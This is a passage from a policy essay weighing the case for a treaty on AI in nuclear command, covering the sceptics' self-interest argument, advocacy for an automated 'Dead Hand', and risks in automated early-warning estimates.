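Sceptics can argue that a treaty would solve a problem that hardly exists. No leader wants to lose the power to decide on nuclear war, and a state that starts one by mistake would probably be destroyed in return. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and AI Frontiers expects that no government will let a machine decide to launch. On this view, the nuclear-armed states will keep control out of self-interest, and negotiations would use up time and goodwill that are needed more for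 dealing with other nuclear dangers.

This is a good argument about the launch decision, and the governments' repeated promises are consistent with it. But it is not quite true that nobody wants automation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear strategy, have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand, and the British experiments suggest that an automated threat might give a ruthless government some advantage.

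Self-interest is also a poorer safeguard at the earlier steps. A leader feels no loss of control when an estimate arrives faster, and a government that fears a surprise attack has a reason to accept more false alarms. A government may underestimate the risk because a system that has never failed seems safe to its users. Each government also mainly considers the danger to itself, not to the country that its software might wrongly identify as the attacker.
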